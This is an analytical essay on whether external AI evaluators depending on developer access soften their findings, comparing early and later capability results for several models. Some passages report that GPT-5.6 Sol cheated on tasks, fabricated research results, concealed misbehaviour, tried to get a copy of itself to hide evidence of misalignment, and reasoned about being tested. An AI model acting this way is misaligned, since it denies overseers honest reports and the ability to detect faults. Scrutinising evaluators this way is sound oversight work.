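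A tester who stopped after a day would have reported about half of what Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol eventually achieved. Ability to do AI research counts as a dangerous ability here because it could let AI speed up its own development, so the lower score from a shorter test favours the developer. Earlier evidence of this kind came mostly from hacking tasks and token budgets.

These results still can't be paired with METR's early ones. METR used a different, constrained version of the task for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. It also tested Mythos 5, whereas Prime Intellect tested Fable 5. Anthropic describes those two as configurations of the same model, but the configuration can affect what a tester can measure.

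#### How fast is Anthropic's research speeding up?

Two results from 2026 contrast sharply on how much AI was speeding up a company's research as a whole. In September, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Opus 5.5 that its internal measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development, and that external testing had produced consistent findings. In November, METR published its assessment of the same question, based on far more internal information. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's main estimate as capabilities advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times, and AI probably being responsible for most of the acceleration.

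METR's estimate, which came within two months of Anthropic's statement, is compatible with that statement being right or wrong, although the two seem to conflict. Anthropic's statement concerned only the acceleration due to AI, while METR's estimate covers all causes. If the pace of progress doubled and AI caused 60% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.6 times the old rate, below Anthropic's threshold. At the top of METR's interval, the same share would give 2.2 times, above the threshold.

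METR found that progress on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores had accelerated 1.9-fold, but it had no decisive evidence of the cause, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic's use of "consistent with" to describe external testing deserves more suspicion than its figures. METR tested Opus 5.5 before release but stated that it did not intend this work to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies. The phrase is accurate if METR found nothing that contradicted Anthropic, but a reader could easily take it to mean that METR had confirmed the conclusion.

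Anthropic has also made its own judgements less flattering over time. In June 2026, it corrected the summary of its system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, changing the alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match the main text. In the card for the 5.1 models, it raised the rating to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in hacking evaluations. The two ratings are for different models, so they don't form a pair either.

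### Too few pairs for a sign test

The table collects these comparisons.

| Model and subject | Early result and effort | Later result and effort | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, time horizon | METR: 2 h 17 min on its original tasks | METR: 55% higher, on a larger set of tasks | Flattering, but the tasks changed |
| GPT-5, hacking | OpenAI: below its threshold, on its own tests | XBOW: more than double its earlier agent's performance, with a specialised scaffold | Not comparable |
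| Mythos Preview, hacking | AISI: early version | AISI: launch version, apparently stronger | Not comparable |
| Mythos 5, AI research | METR: 38 hard tasks, no upper limit found | Prime Intellect: Fable 5 closed 81.7% of the gap in 8.7 days | Not comparable |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, AI research | METR: three time horizons, none robust | Prime Intellect: 35.9% of the gap in 6.1 days | Not comparable |
| Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, AI research | METR: ten business days each, a handful of tasks | Kinniment and colleagues: new, longer tasks for public models | Not comparable |
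| Anthropic's pace of research | Anthropic: no sustained doubling due to AI | METR: about double from all causes, with extensive internal information | Not comparable |

GPT-5's time horizon is the only result for which both sides have a number on the same measure. A sign test on one pair always gives p = 1, so it can't show whether the results lean in the developer's favour.

It would be a mistake to relax the rules and count every row in which the early result sounds more reassuring, which would add GPT-5's time horizon, GPT-5's hacking ability, Mythos Preview and Anthropic's pace of research. GPT-5 appears twice, and each of the four has an obvious explanation other than softening, such as new tasks or a stronger version of the model. Contrasts like these are also more likely to be published than confirmations. Counting them would give four positives out of four, or p = 0.125, and the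 same problems would apply even if that figure were smaller.

Nobody appears to have published a study that pools results from testers who depend on developers for access and checks whether those results lean in the developer's favour. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models or groups of models, labelling 12 as partnerships with a developer and 3 as having no company involvement. No model appears under both labels, which may help explain the lack of such a study. The partnerships all concern models from OpenAI or Anthropic, while the other three reports concern models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen.

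If METR's reports on its partners' models were gentler, we couldn't tell from the catalogue whether partnership was the reason, because the models also differ in strength, developer and date. The partner label isn't a reliable sign of early access either, since METR published its report on GPT-4o in August 2024, about three months after its launch.

### Harsh findings before release

Testers that depend on developers for access have published unwelcome findings, which counts against the idea that they soften everything. METR's pre-release figure for GPT-5 was the longest time horizon it had measured up to then, and a tester determined to make the model look harmless would not have chosen to publish it. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of posts on LessWrong, compared the figure with the previous record, 1 hour and 50 minutes for Grok 4.

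METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol was harsher. Besides the cheating, METR reported that the model had concealed misbehaviour and, in incidents OpenAI had shared, had tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. METR also saw the model reason about the test environment, which makes its good behaviour in tests less informative.

METR found it partly reassuring that OpenAI had noticed these incidents and passed them on, because it thought OpenAI would probably notice worse tendencies too. But METR also warned that a later model with fewer visible faults might just have learned to avoid detection, and that ordinary pre-release testing could not rule this out. A sceptic could say that METR's reassuring wording softened the findings, though this warning counts against that reading.

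METR's conclusion that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models is easier to question. METR had no robust measurement of its own, so it relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. If developers' scores are about 5 points too high on average, as SPAR found, the inflation would have made the model look more capable and METR's conclusion more cautious. Scores that OpenAI chose not to share could have had the opposite effect.

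According to the trade magazine R&D World, OpenAI acknowledged in its own system card that the model cheated on tasks and fabricated research results. METR therefore risked less by reporting the cheating than it would have by revealing something OpenAI denied, which makes its report weaker evidence of independence. METR's judgement in early 2026 that Anthropic had not adequately supported a conclusion about automated research is better evidence of candour, because METR openly disagreed with Anthropic.

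Even a long list of harsh findings can't show how many others a tester left out. Suppose one tester makes five serious criticisms and publishes all of them, while another makes fifteen and publishes only the five the developer has already conceded. Their reports would look equally frank. The second tester's published criticisms might even make readers trust the reassuring parts of its report more.
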